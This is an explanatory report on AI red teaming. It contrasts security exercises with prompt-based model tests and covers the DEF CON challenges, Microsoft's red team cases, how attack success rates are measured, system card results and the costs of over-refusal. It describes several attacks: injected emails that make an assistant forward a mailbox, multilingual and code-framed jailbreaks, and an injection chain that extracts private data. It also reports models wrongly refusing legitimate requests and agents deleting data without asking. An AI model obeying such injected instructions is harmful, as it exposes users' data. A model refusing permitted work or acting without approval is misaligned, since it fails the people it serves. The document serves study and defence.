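Security engineers call such a staged attack a red team exercise. According to CSET, the name comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which the enemy team was red and the home team blue. Security professionals borrowed it for tests in which one group tries to break into a building or a computer network and another tries to keep it out. AI developers then adopted the name, and many now use it for a narrower activity, in which testers send requests to a model to see whether it will produce something harmful. A provider that says it has "red-teamed" the clinic's assistant may have tried to break into the system, tested the model with such requests, or both.

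### A staged attack on the clinic

A security red team would start from an objective, such as getting the patients' mail, and agree with the clinic's managers on the methods it may use. It might send the assistant an email with a hidden instruction. If that failed, the team might telephone the receptionist and pose as the software supplier, try passwords from an old data leak, or look for an unpatched server. Most of the staff would not know the attack was a test.

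Khlaaf describes the aim as a realistic test of an organisation's ability to detect and respond to a staged attack, and of how well its defences hold up. The result therefore depends largely on what the defenders do. If the hidden instruction works and the assistant forwards the mailbox, the clinic's IT contractor may still notice the unusual traffic within minutes and cut the assistant off. That would show that the assistant is weak but the clinic's defence works. The same mistake by the model would be a much bigger problem if nobody noticed it until the red team handed in its report.

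### Sending requests to a model

AI red teaming usually needs only a chat window or a programming interface. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. The instructions can be simple, as in a 2022 exercise where Anthropic told participants to "make the AI behave badly". In the automated methods, a second language model typically writes the attacks. Its instructions usually give it a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant, and often state that no ethical constraints apply.

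An evaluator then judges whether each attempt succeeded. The evaluator may be a person, a classifier, another language model or a simple search for refusal phrases. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that 66 of 76 red-teaming papers reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful. Whether these rates are valid is a separate measurement problem.

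| | Security red team exercise | Prompt-based test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An organisation, with its staff, software and premises | A model, sometimes with its filters |
| Whom the testers imitate | An attacker with an objective | A user who wants forbidden output, or nobody in particular |
| Input | Any method within the agreed rules, including deception of staff | Text, and sometimes images |
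| Result | An account of the routes that worked and how the defenders reacted | Transcripts and an attack success rate |
| Success for the testers | They reach the objective | An evaluator judges a response harmful |
| Success for the defenders | They notice the attack and stop it | The model refuses |
| Usual follow-up | Changes to software, permissions, monitoring and staff training | More training for the model, or new filters |

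At the clinic, the security exercise would have a good chance of exposing the mailbox problem, but its testers would have no reason to ask for a slur. A prompt-based test would probably produce the slur and might produce the pathogen instructions. Neither would reliably find the wrong dose, because few testers would think to ask about opening hours.

Even for the pathogen, a prompt-based test answers only part of the question. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't test whether a user could do anything with it. It adds that the reports rarely include a baseline, such as what a motivated person could achieve with an ordinary web search. Dangerous-looking biology in a transcript may give a would-be poisoner no more help than a library would.

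After conversations at a hacker conference in August 2024, CSET (2024) concluded that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing models with adversarial prompts. People at the conference implicitly treated attacks on the software around the model as a different kind of evaluation. CSET considers both important but says neither can replace the other, because they assess different things and require different expertise and test environments.

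### Objections from security specialists

In March 2023, Khlaaf objected to the use of the borrowed name "red teaming" for AI studies that probed a language model for harmful outputs and then updated the model. By Khlaaf's direction-of-harm test, such probing is safety work rather than security work. Khlaaf thinks the appropriate technique is probably boundary or stress testing, in which engineers feed a system edge cases and fringe inputs to uncover unknown failures. As with other borrowed terms, the wrong name may make the work seem more rigorous than it is.

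The term "stress testing" describes some red teaming well. A tester who sends the clinic's assistant misspelt drug names, or three questions in one message, is looking for unusual inputs that cause trouble. But a tester who reads each refusal and rewords the request is adapting to the assistant's responses, as the employee who wanted the slur did. The term doesn't cover this adaptation, which is the part of the work closest to security.

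Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village, a group that runs AI events at security conferences, complained more bluntly in 2024 that a new wave of "AI red teamers" does not know the field's history. In his abstract for a talk at the BSidesLV conference, which appears in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, he points out that the first documented vulnerability in a machine-learning model dates from 2004 and that several teams have managed such risks for more than a decade. Some of the newcomers do "brand safety work" by making it harder for models to say bad things, and others run safety assessments such as bias tests. Cattell thinks neither is really red teaming, because there is no adversary. He includes himself among those who have abused the term, since he organised what he calls the "misnamed" Generative Red Team in 2023.

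He is right about bias tests. If an assistant gives worse advice to patients with foreign names, nobody has attacked it. His argument is weaker for the slur, because the employee does work against the provider's rule, though such cases often have no victim. "Brand safety" is a poor description of a test for pathogen instructions, because that test concerns far more than the provider's reputation.

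Richard Harang, a security architect at the chip company NVIDIA, was more concerned with what testers leave out. In his abstract for the 2024 Black Hat security conference, also in tl;dr sec's collection, he says most security research on language models either covers social harms, bias and content moderation or examines the model alone and ignores the applications around it. He says less attention has gone to confidentiality, integrity and availability across the whole integrated application, where NVIDIA finds most of the "non-transferable risk". The abstract does not define that phrase. In risk management, a company transfers a risk when an insurer or supplier takes it on, so Harang probably means the risk that stays with whoever builds the application.

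The clinic example shows why this is plausible. The clinic can choose a model whose provider has tested it for slurs and weapons, but the provider does not know which mailboxes the clinic has connected or where the assistant may send mail. Only a test of the clinic's own installation would reveal these details. According to NVIDIA, Harang's talk emphasised trust boundaries, tracing the flow of data, and giving each component no more access than it needs. His claim rests on experience with dozens of NVIDIA's own applications, but the abstract gives no counts, so the claim is informed testimony from one company.

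The harshest criticism came in early 2025, when the hacker conference DEF CON and the University of Chicago published the first *Hackers' Almanack*, with a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The chapter argues that "a collection of great hacks" has not made systems secure, and that developers first need to decide systematically what an AI system should and should not do. Red-team attacks would then be one of several kinds of test. In an excerpt in the same chapter, Cattell says that ordinary evaluations look for known problems whereas red teaming looks for unknown ones, but that people who use "red team" about AI models now mean little more than "evaluate". He wants security to make any break "expensive and short lived", and proposes adapting disclosure programmes from software security.

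In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and research and reached a milder conclusion. They accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea" that may be valuable for describing ways to reduce harm, but warn that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective but don't protect anyone.

### Twenty-one tasks at DEF CON 31

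The event that Cattell called misnamed took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas, with White House support. Participants tested models built by Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42 per cent, although the slides give the rate as 45.39 per cent.

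The organisers set 21 tasks. Each finding was a single conversation in which the model did what the task described. The slides give the number of conversations for each task, and the table below groups the tasks by what the participant had to obtain.

| What the participant had to obtain | Tasks | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false or contradictory statement | Bad maths, contradictions, defamation, and misinformation on geography, politics, economics, law and citizens' rights | 5,957 | 34% |
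| A secret or special access | A hidden credit card number; administrator rights | 3,728 | 21% |
| Bias or an offensive view | Demographic bias, stereotypes, overcorrection for minority groups, excuses for human rights violations | 2,213 | 13% |
| A false claim by the model about itself | That it is human; that it holds a professional qualification | 2,117 | 12% |
| A harmful response of an open kind | Known and unknown prompt injections; harmful tasks in other languages | 1,735 | 10% |
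| Harmful advice | Secret surveillance of a person; bad security practices | 1,719 | 10% |

Offensive views therefore took up a modest part of the event, although some open-ended tasks also produced them. Falsehoods took up much more. Participants did the credit card and administrator tasks by chatting, although these tasks resemble security work because they involve confidentiality and unauthorised access. The card number was fake. Participants seeking administrator rights had to persuade a model playing the systems administrator of an invented company, AcmeCo, and the rules forbade prompt injection. The graders scored what the model said, and the contest had no defending team whose reactions they could assess.

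ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules, but easy to lead into inaccuracies. The organisers later reported, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. Participants asked for a story or a role play, or spoke with authority on a subject until the model agreed with them. The organisers warn that innocent users may do the same by accident. A patient who writes confidently that she has always taken 50 milligrams could steer the clinic's assistant towards a wrong answer.

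The results cannot be used to rank the eight models, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied whole systems with additional safety layers. The published conversations also do not identify the company that supplied each model.

### Testing a document at DEF CON 32

For the second Generative Red Team, in August 2024, the organisers changed what counted as a finding. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a vendor can dismiss any single bad output as statistically irrelevant, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. Participants would have to submit a set of examples that showed a tendency.

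The participants all tested one model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model, WildGuard, filtering harmful requests and answers. They judged it against its model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it should perform. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* gives an example of a claim from the card, that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer does not contradict this claim, because it allows for up to five in a hundred. A participant would need to test enough questions to show that the true rate was higher than 5 per cent.

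*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports. A panel judged each report on its significance, evidence and whether the behaviour violated the documentation. The organisers had $10,000 for prizes and paid out $7,400 according to the paper, or $7,850 according to the *Almanack*.

The organisers gave participants little direction, but most tried to get past the guardrails and elicit harmful output. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the kind of people who attend DEF CON. The panel most often rejected reports because they showed one instance of a known type of failure, not a systematic flaw. To keep participants engaged, it introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants then began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped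 paying for single ones. One security engineer was frustrated at first but learned to build the statistical case for a systematic flaw, and earned $2,350.

The panel also struggled to decide what was harmful. Sometimes that depended on what the user intended to do with the answer, and sometimes on the country. A depiction of a religious figure, for example, may be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. These problems are typical of content policy, and a security red team that has copied a database does not face them.

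While processing the reports, the panel found a weakness in how the parts of its own system worked together. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo might not follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier. A test of either model alone could have missed this weakness.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher, won the prize for the best single submission. He had begun with a jailbreak, getting instructions for a bioterror attack by switching between languages and asking for the answer as a computer program. His winning submission used a much simpler method. He posed as a lawyer and asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada, and the model described them. He wrote 20 such prompts and recorded how often each succeeded. By his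 account, contestants were meant to approach the model card adversarially, rather than the model.

This finding involves no attacker. An honest lawyer who misremembered the name of a bill could make the same request, and the answer would harm that lawyer. The case resembles the clinic's wrong dose much more than the forwarded mailbox. It led to a new warning on the model card that OLMo may accidentally give professional advice and does not replace a qualified professional, which corrects the document but helps only lawyers who read it.

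### One team for both tests at Microsoft

Microsoft makes a good case for keeping the different tests together. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that the company's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. The team grew out of Microsoft's existing red teams and became official in 2018. In 2021 it concentrated on application security, and since then it has increasingly looked for harmful content as well.

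The team describes every case by its system, actor, tactics and techniques, weakness and impact. The actor may be hostile, such as a scammer, or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Impacts fall under security, such as data theft, or under safety, which in this scheme means illegal and harmful content such as hate speech or child abuse material. In an example very close to the clinic's, a scammer uses prompt injection to make a mail assistant show the user a malicious link, and the impact depends on what happens when the user clicks it.

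If the clinic's provider had logged its reports this way, it could not have merged the slur with the pathogen or lost track of the stranger who sent the email. The wrong dose is harder to classify. The scheme can record that an innocent patient asked the question, but its examples of safety impacts are all kinds of content that a provider would forbid, and a provider would forbid a dose only when it is wrong.

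Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft advise testers to start from the possible impacts and work backwards to the attacks, which is close to the hazard analysis that Khlaaf recommends. The same model deserves much more attention when it summarises patients' records than when it helps a novelist, and a small model with only a rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need CBRN tests. Like Cattell, the team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, because benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined. In one red-teaming exercise, the team connected a jailbroken model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish.

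Other operations also targeted the software around the model. In one, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify the software's internal functions. They then planted an injection that made the system write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A tester interested only in the model's words might have stopped at the first step.

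In another case, the serious finding was a flaw in ordinary software rather than in a model's behaviour. An AI application for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, that allowed server-side request forgery. In this long-established type of attack, an outsider gets a server to send requests for them and so reaches internal systems they cannot contact directly. Here, an attacker could do this by uploading a specially made video file. The remedy was to update FFmpeg and isolate it from the rest of the system, whereas training the model to refuse requests would not have helped.

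This case supports Harang as much as it supports a combined team, since the risk lay in the integrated application. But a team that only wrote prompts would not have found that risk, just as a team that only looked for old software flaws would have missed the telephone scam. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats AI red teaming as a specialised development of cyber red teaming, which has to adapt as companies build AI into their systems. The Microsoft evidence is limited because it is the team's own account of selected cases and does not compare the severity of its security and content findings.

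### How much of the effort goes into offensive text?

Cattell and Harang give the impression that AI red teamers spend much of their time on slurs and other embarrassing output. Recent reviews partly support this. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) calls the attack success rate, which it defines as the proportion of probes that yield a jailbroken response, the standard measure of an AI application's "security posture". The clinic's assistant could score very well on that measure and still forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

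But testers try to obtain many kinds of text besides slurs. Wan and colleagues found that researchers most often reused AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful behaviours that includes making bombs, hacking and writing fake news. Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none, so an old list may determine what many later studies look for. CySecBench, one of the collections that Srivastava and colleagues discuss, deals entirely with cyberattacks, but its prompts test whether the model will help a user attack somebody else's system, not whether an attacker can compromise the AI system itself.

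Testing tools mix the categories too. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a system that sends a model about seven thousand harmful prompts from sixteen data sets, covering bias, toxicity, weapons, cyberattacks, copyright and privacy. The same system draws on a catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports a similar mixture in companies, where the boundaries between red teaming, algorithm audits and content moderation have become increasingly blurred.

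Interviews give even less support to the idea that offensive text dominates. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming data sets. Twenty saw the work as searching the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that succeed, and only two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen concentrated on single exchanges, which leaves out attackers who build up to a request over a long conversation. However, 15 of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry. The researchers also excluded projects on security exploits and code generation when choosing whom to invite.

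The larger reviews have the same gap. Feffer and colleagues excluded work on cybersecurity red teaming, and Wan and colleagues searched academic venues for papers on text-based models and agents, so their counts may miss company reports. The reviews show that published AI red teaming is largely about getting harmful text out of models, but not how much effort companies put into securing whole applications. There is also little evidence that red teaming favours offensive text in particular. At DEF CON 31, where the organisers counted every conversation, tasks about bias and offensive views accounted for about one in eight.

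The choice of tasks at such an event limits what anyone can find. To test the effect of instructions, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets from earlier exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same attacking model used the resulting 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often with very general or very specific instructions than with those in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's designers decide what range of risks it covers, and that nobody can interpret the results without seeing the instructions.

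## Measurement: what a single safety score hides

A red-teaming exercise usually produces a percentage, and a provider may combine several of these into one safety score. The clinic's provider could announce that its assistant passes 97 per cent of safety tests. That figure is hard to interpret because each of the four failures in the clinic's reports has to be measured by a different number.

For the slur, the useful number is the violation rate over ordinary traffic, meaning the share of real conversations in which the assistant breaks a content rule. A provider can estimate it by counting violations in a random sample of conversations. An average works here because each additional slur does about as much harm as the last. At one violation in 10,000 conversations, a service with a million conversations a day produces about 100 violations a day, and the provider can decide whether reducing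 that number is worth the money.

An average is also a suitable measure of dosing errors, provided that the clinic divides by the number of answers that mention a medicine. If it divides by all the assistant's messages, thousands of harmless answers about opening hours will make the assistant look safe. The clinic should also count a tenfold overdose as much worse than a rounding error.

For the forwarded mailbox, the clinic instead needs to know the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once, because he can keep changing his email until one works.

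The assistant's contribution to the pathogen risk is the capability it adds, weighted by the severity of the harm. Suppose a person's chance of making a working weapon is *p₀* without the assistant and *p₁* with it, and the weapon would kill *H* people. The assistant then adds (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H* expected deaths per attempt. If it raises the chance from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, and the weapon would kill 10,000 people, it adds one expected death per attempt. Nobody can estimate these quantities so precisely, but a count of harmful answers leaves out both the person's chance without help and the size of the harm.

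### A pooled benchmark

Suppose that the provider runs 1,000 tests and gets these results:

| Type of test | Tests | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Help with weapons | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| All tests | 1,000 | 3.1% | 31 |

The assistant passes almost 97 per cent of the tests, although one injection in four works. The score also rewards the wrong repairs. Halving the offensive-language failures, from an expected 9 to 4.5, improves the pooled failure rate by 0.45 percentage points, to 2.65 per cent. Ending every weapons failure improves it by only 0.2 points, to 2.9 per cent. A manager whose bonus depends on the score therefore has an incentive to fix offensive language first.

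The provider can improve the score without changing the assistant. Another 1,000 offensive-language tests with the same 1 per cent failure rate would bring the total to 41 failures in 2,000 tests, or 2.05 per cent.

Giving each type of test equal weight would produce an average failure rate of 12 per cent. That is a better warning about prompt injection, but it still treats a slur and help with a weapon as equally serious. Any set of weights determines how much one counts relative to the other, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which weights were used.

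Twenty weapons tests are also too few to give much confidence. A model that fails 14 per cent of the time would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. The provider could therefore report a perfect result on weapons despite a serious weakness.

A pooled score has some use as an alarm. If the provider runs the same 1,000 tests on every version of the assistant, a jump from 3 to 6 per cent means something has gone wrong. The provider would still have to look at the separate rates to find out what.

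### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the chance that one malicious email gets the assistant to forward the mailbox. The chance that the email fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* emails all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case, the attacker succeeds at least once, so the chance of at least one success is

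1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1 per cent and *k* = 100, the chance that every email fails is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of getting the mailbox. He reaches an even chance after 69 emails and a 95 per cent chance after about 300. To keep his chance at 1 per cent over 100 emails, the clinic would have to reduce *p* to about one in 10,000.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions because he learns from his failures. Suppose his first ten emails each have a 1 per cent chance of success, and what he learns raises the chance to 10 per cent for each of the next ten. His chance of at least one success in 20 emails is then 1 − 0.99^10 × 0.9^10, or about 68 per cent, which is higher than that of the attacker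 who sent 100 emails without learning anything.

The formula can also mislead when *p* is an average over different attacks. For example, an assistant that always obeys one of 100 kinds of malicious instruction and never obeys the other 99 has an average failure rate of 1 per cent. An attacker who tries each kind once is certain to succeed, but one who keeps repeating any of the 99 never will. A benchmark that reports only the average would give this assistant the same score as one that fails at random 1 per cent of the time.

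### Comparing attack success rates

Two attack success rates may look comparable even when they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing such rates. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how other patients would fare.

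A threat model defines this underlying probability by specifying three things. The success criteria determine which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover the attackers' resources and knowledge, such as how many attempts they get. For the clinic, success could mean that mail reaches an outside address, the goals could be the kinds of data strangers might want, and the conditions could allow 100 emails from someone who has never seen the assistant's settings.

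Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a valid comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A doctor would reject a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, means that the tests measure those probabilities.

Their main example of incoherence comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways to jailbreak the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang's method, Generation Exploitation, changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for Generation Exploitation and 31 per cent for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But Generation Exploitation sampled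 eight responses at each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient used only one response. If one response has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 392 is about 98 per cent. The gap between the methods could therefore come largely from the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. In an earlier study, the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat had complied with 31 per cent of 160 supposedly harmful requests when each was sent once without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one successful response for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable,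 but anyone who claims to have an effective new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the original request.

Many of the requests behind the 31 per cent figure were harmless. Each was meant to violate a provider's usage policy, but the adult-content requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They judged seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list mostly shows that the model will discuss certain topics.

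### Errors by the judge

The evaluator that decides whether an attack succeeded, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the judge, can distort the rate as well. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful responses 50 per cent of the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's responses. The measured rates are still 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, while for the second model the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. The second model looks more dangerous only because the judge makes different errors on its responses.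 Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, an error that was rare with other models.

A judge that scores jailbreak attempts becomes less useful as models get harder to attack, because false alarms make up more of the successes it records. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) tested nine language models with 25 jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, using a judge that was right 92 per cent of the time. Suppose such a judge misclassifies 8 per cent of harmful responses and 8 per cent of harmless ones. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the errors cancel out and the measured rate is correct. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the measured rate is 8.8 per cent, and about nine in ten of the recorded successes are false alarms.

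Red teaming that looks only for examples is still useful. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the person who repairs it may not need a rate. Problems arise when somebody uses the rates to rank models.

### What recent system cards measure

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its test results. The leading laboratories do not usually combine all the results into one safety score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate measures for content safety, jailbreaks, prompt injection, and biological and cyber capabilities. The table compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

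| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, OpenAI's automated attacks | 96.23% | 99.79% | Average share of queries in which the model resisted |
| Hidden instructions, attacks from the testing company Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% | Chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts |
| Unintended outcomes in office tasks | 8.0% | 3.0% | Overall rate, for example of leaked data or unauthorised payments |
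| Severe biology requests | 94.3% | 99.8% | Rate of safe responses |
| Hacking challenges set by the testing company Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Challenges solved |

A buyer who reads that GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt-injection attacks on 99.79 per cent of queries may think the problem is solved, and one who reads that attackers succeed 8.5 per cent of the time may not connect that figure to the mailbox. If each attempt has an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance is about 98 per cent. Over 15 attempts, the same formula gives about 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, well below Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent, but the two figures don't contradict each other because the tests use different attacks.

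OpenAI also accounts for repeated attempts in its test of jailbreaks that adapt over several messages. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attacks, so the test becomes harder to pass as *n* increases.

The hacking result is hard to fit into any safety score, because a model that solves more challenges is more useful to people who protect computers and more dangerous when used by people who attack them. Counting each solved challenge as a failure would penalise skill, but ignoring the challenges would leave out the main reason for strict safeguards.

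A score for a single category can still pool different failures. The office tasks are close to tests for accidental failure, because they put the model in email, messaging and sales software with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. Telling GPT-6 Astra when to stop and ask for approval reduced its overall rate of unintended outcomes from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but the rate of data leaving the system went from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. A clinic worried about data leaving its mailbox would not benefit from the improvement in the overall rate.

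OpenAI tests for content violations on conversations it chose because earlier models had handled them badly. This makes sense for tracking progress, since a random sample would contain few failures. But OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic, so they do not show how often users would encounter violations in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI has something closer to a traffic-based measure for its coding agent. It replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees with the new model and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at the two highest severity levels, or 0.063 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or 0.135 per cent. These rates are far lower than those for the office tasks, mainly because OpenAI designed the office tasks to cause trouble. The monitor can also miss misbehaviour,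 and the employees' tasks may not resemble what customers ask for.

Google splits the categories between documents. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists automated tests of content safety, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The model card gives its content results as changes from the previous model. For text safety, the change from Gemini 3.0 Pro was 0.10 percentage points, which Google labels "non-egregious". A change of that size could be trivial if the earlier model broke the rules in 5 per cent of tests, but would double the violations if the earlier rate was 0.1 per cent.

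Separate measures matter even when a model is broadly similar to its predecessor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It also reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved and that cyber capabilities increased. A pooled score for this model could have risen or fallen depending on how many tests of each kind went into it. Results also differed within content safety in Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports performance in line with previous models overall but worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

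A score for the finished product can also hide the failure of one of its layers. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, covers several configurations of a newer OpenAI model. One test asks for help to evade screening, the checks meant to catch dangerous biological orders. With the full production safeguards, the model refused every time, but an early version without the separate classifiers that look for dangerous biology rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the full product would have shown perfect refusal both before and after the update.

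### Wrongful refusals

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful answers. A nurse who needs to know the maximum dose of a sedative would get no help from it, and the delay could hurt a patient. So developers also measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses legitimate requests.

The two errors often trade off against each other. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cyber requests to its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern in biology. Its rate of safe responses to severe requests rose from 94.3 to 99.8 per cent, while its wrongful refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. OpenAI calls the doubling a slight regression, but it reports that both errors fell across its wider set of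 content tests. A biologist who saw only the overall result would not know that wrongful refusals had risen in biology.

The effect of such a trade depends on who sends the requests. Suppose a service receives 100 severe biology requests and a million benign ones, and the test rates apply to them. Changing from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would prevent between five and six unsafe answers and add 11,000 wrongful refusals. That may be a good exchange if one of the prevented answers would have helped somebody cause a pandemic, but a poor one if they all repeated a textbook. Judging the exchange therefore requires an estimate of severity as well as the two rates.

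Over-refusal can affect specialists far more often than the public. OpenAI tested whether its models would help people who defend computer systems, for example by writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these exploit tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a configuration for approved defenders. The low figure is partly deliberate, since criminals also want working exploits, but the same safeguards hinder defenders who lack special access.

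Refusals also complicate tests of dangerous capability, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 63.33 per cent when refusals were counted as wrong and 90 per cent when they were counted as correct. The expert baseline was 80 per cent, so whether the model appeared better or worse than the experts depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio excluded refused questions when scoring its own tests of the model. OpenAI's two scores are consistent with 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, in which case SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, on OpenAI's test.

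Independent testers faced a similar choice with Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a question sent through the API, the tester received only a refusal. The tester could count the task as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to measure what Fable 5 itself could do, while others measured the service, including its refusals and substitute answers. Estimating how much the model could help a poisoner requires the first kind of measurement, while a clinic choosing an assistant needs the second.

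## Flaw reports and bug bounties: what companies accept as a vulnerability

Developers' tests never find every weakness in a product. Customers and outside researchers who find others after release can send the provider a flaw report, a notice that something can go wrong, whether or not it has caused harm yet. Many software companies also pay for reports that meet the published rules of a bug bounty, and those rules have to define a vulnerability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the definition behind the main public catalogue of software flaws, under which a vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The forwarded mailbox fits this definition, but the slur, the pathogen instructions and the wrong dose do not, so AI companies have had to decide how to handle reports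 of such problems.

### Four companies' rules

If a researcher reproduces all four of the clinic's failures and reports them to the company that supplied the assistant, the response will depend on whether that company is Microsoft, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

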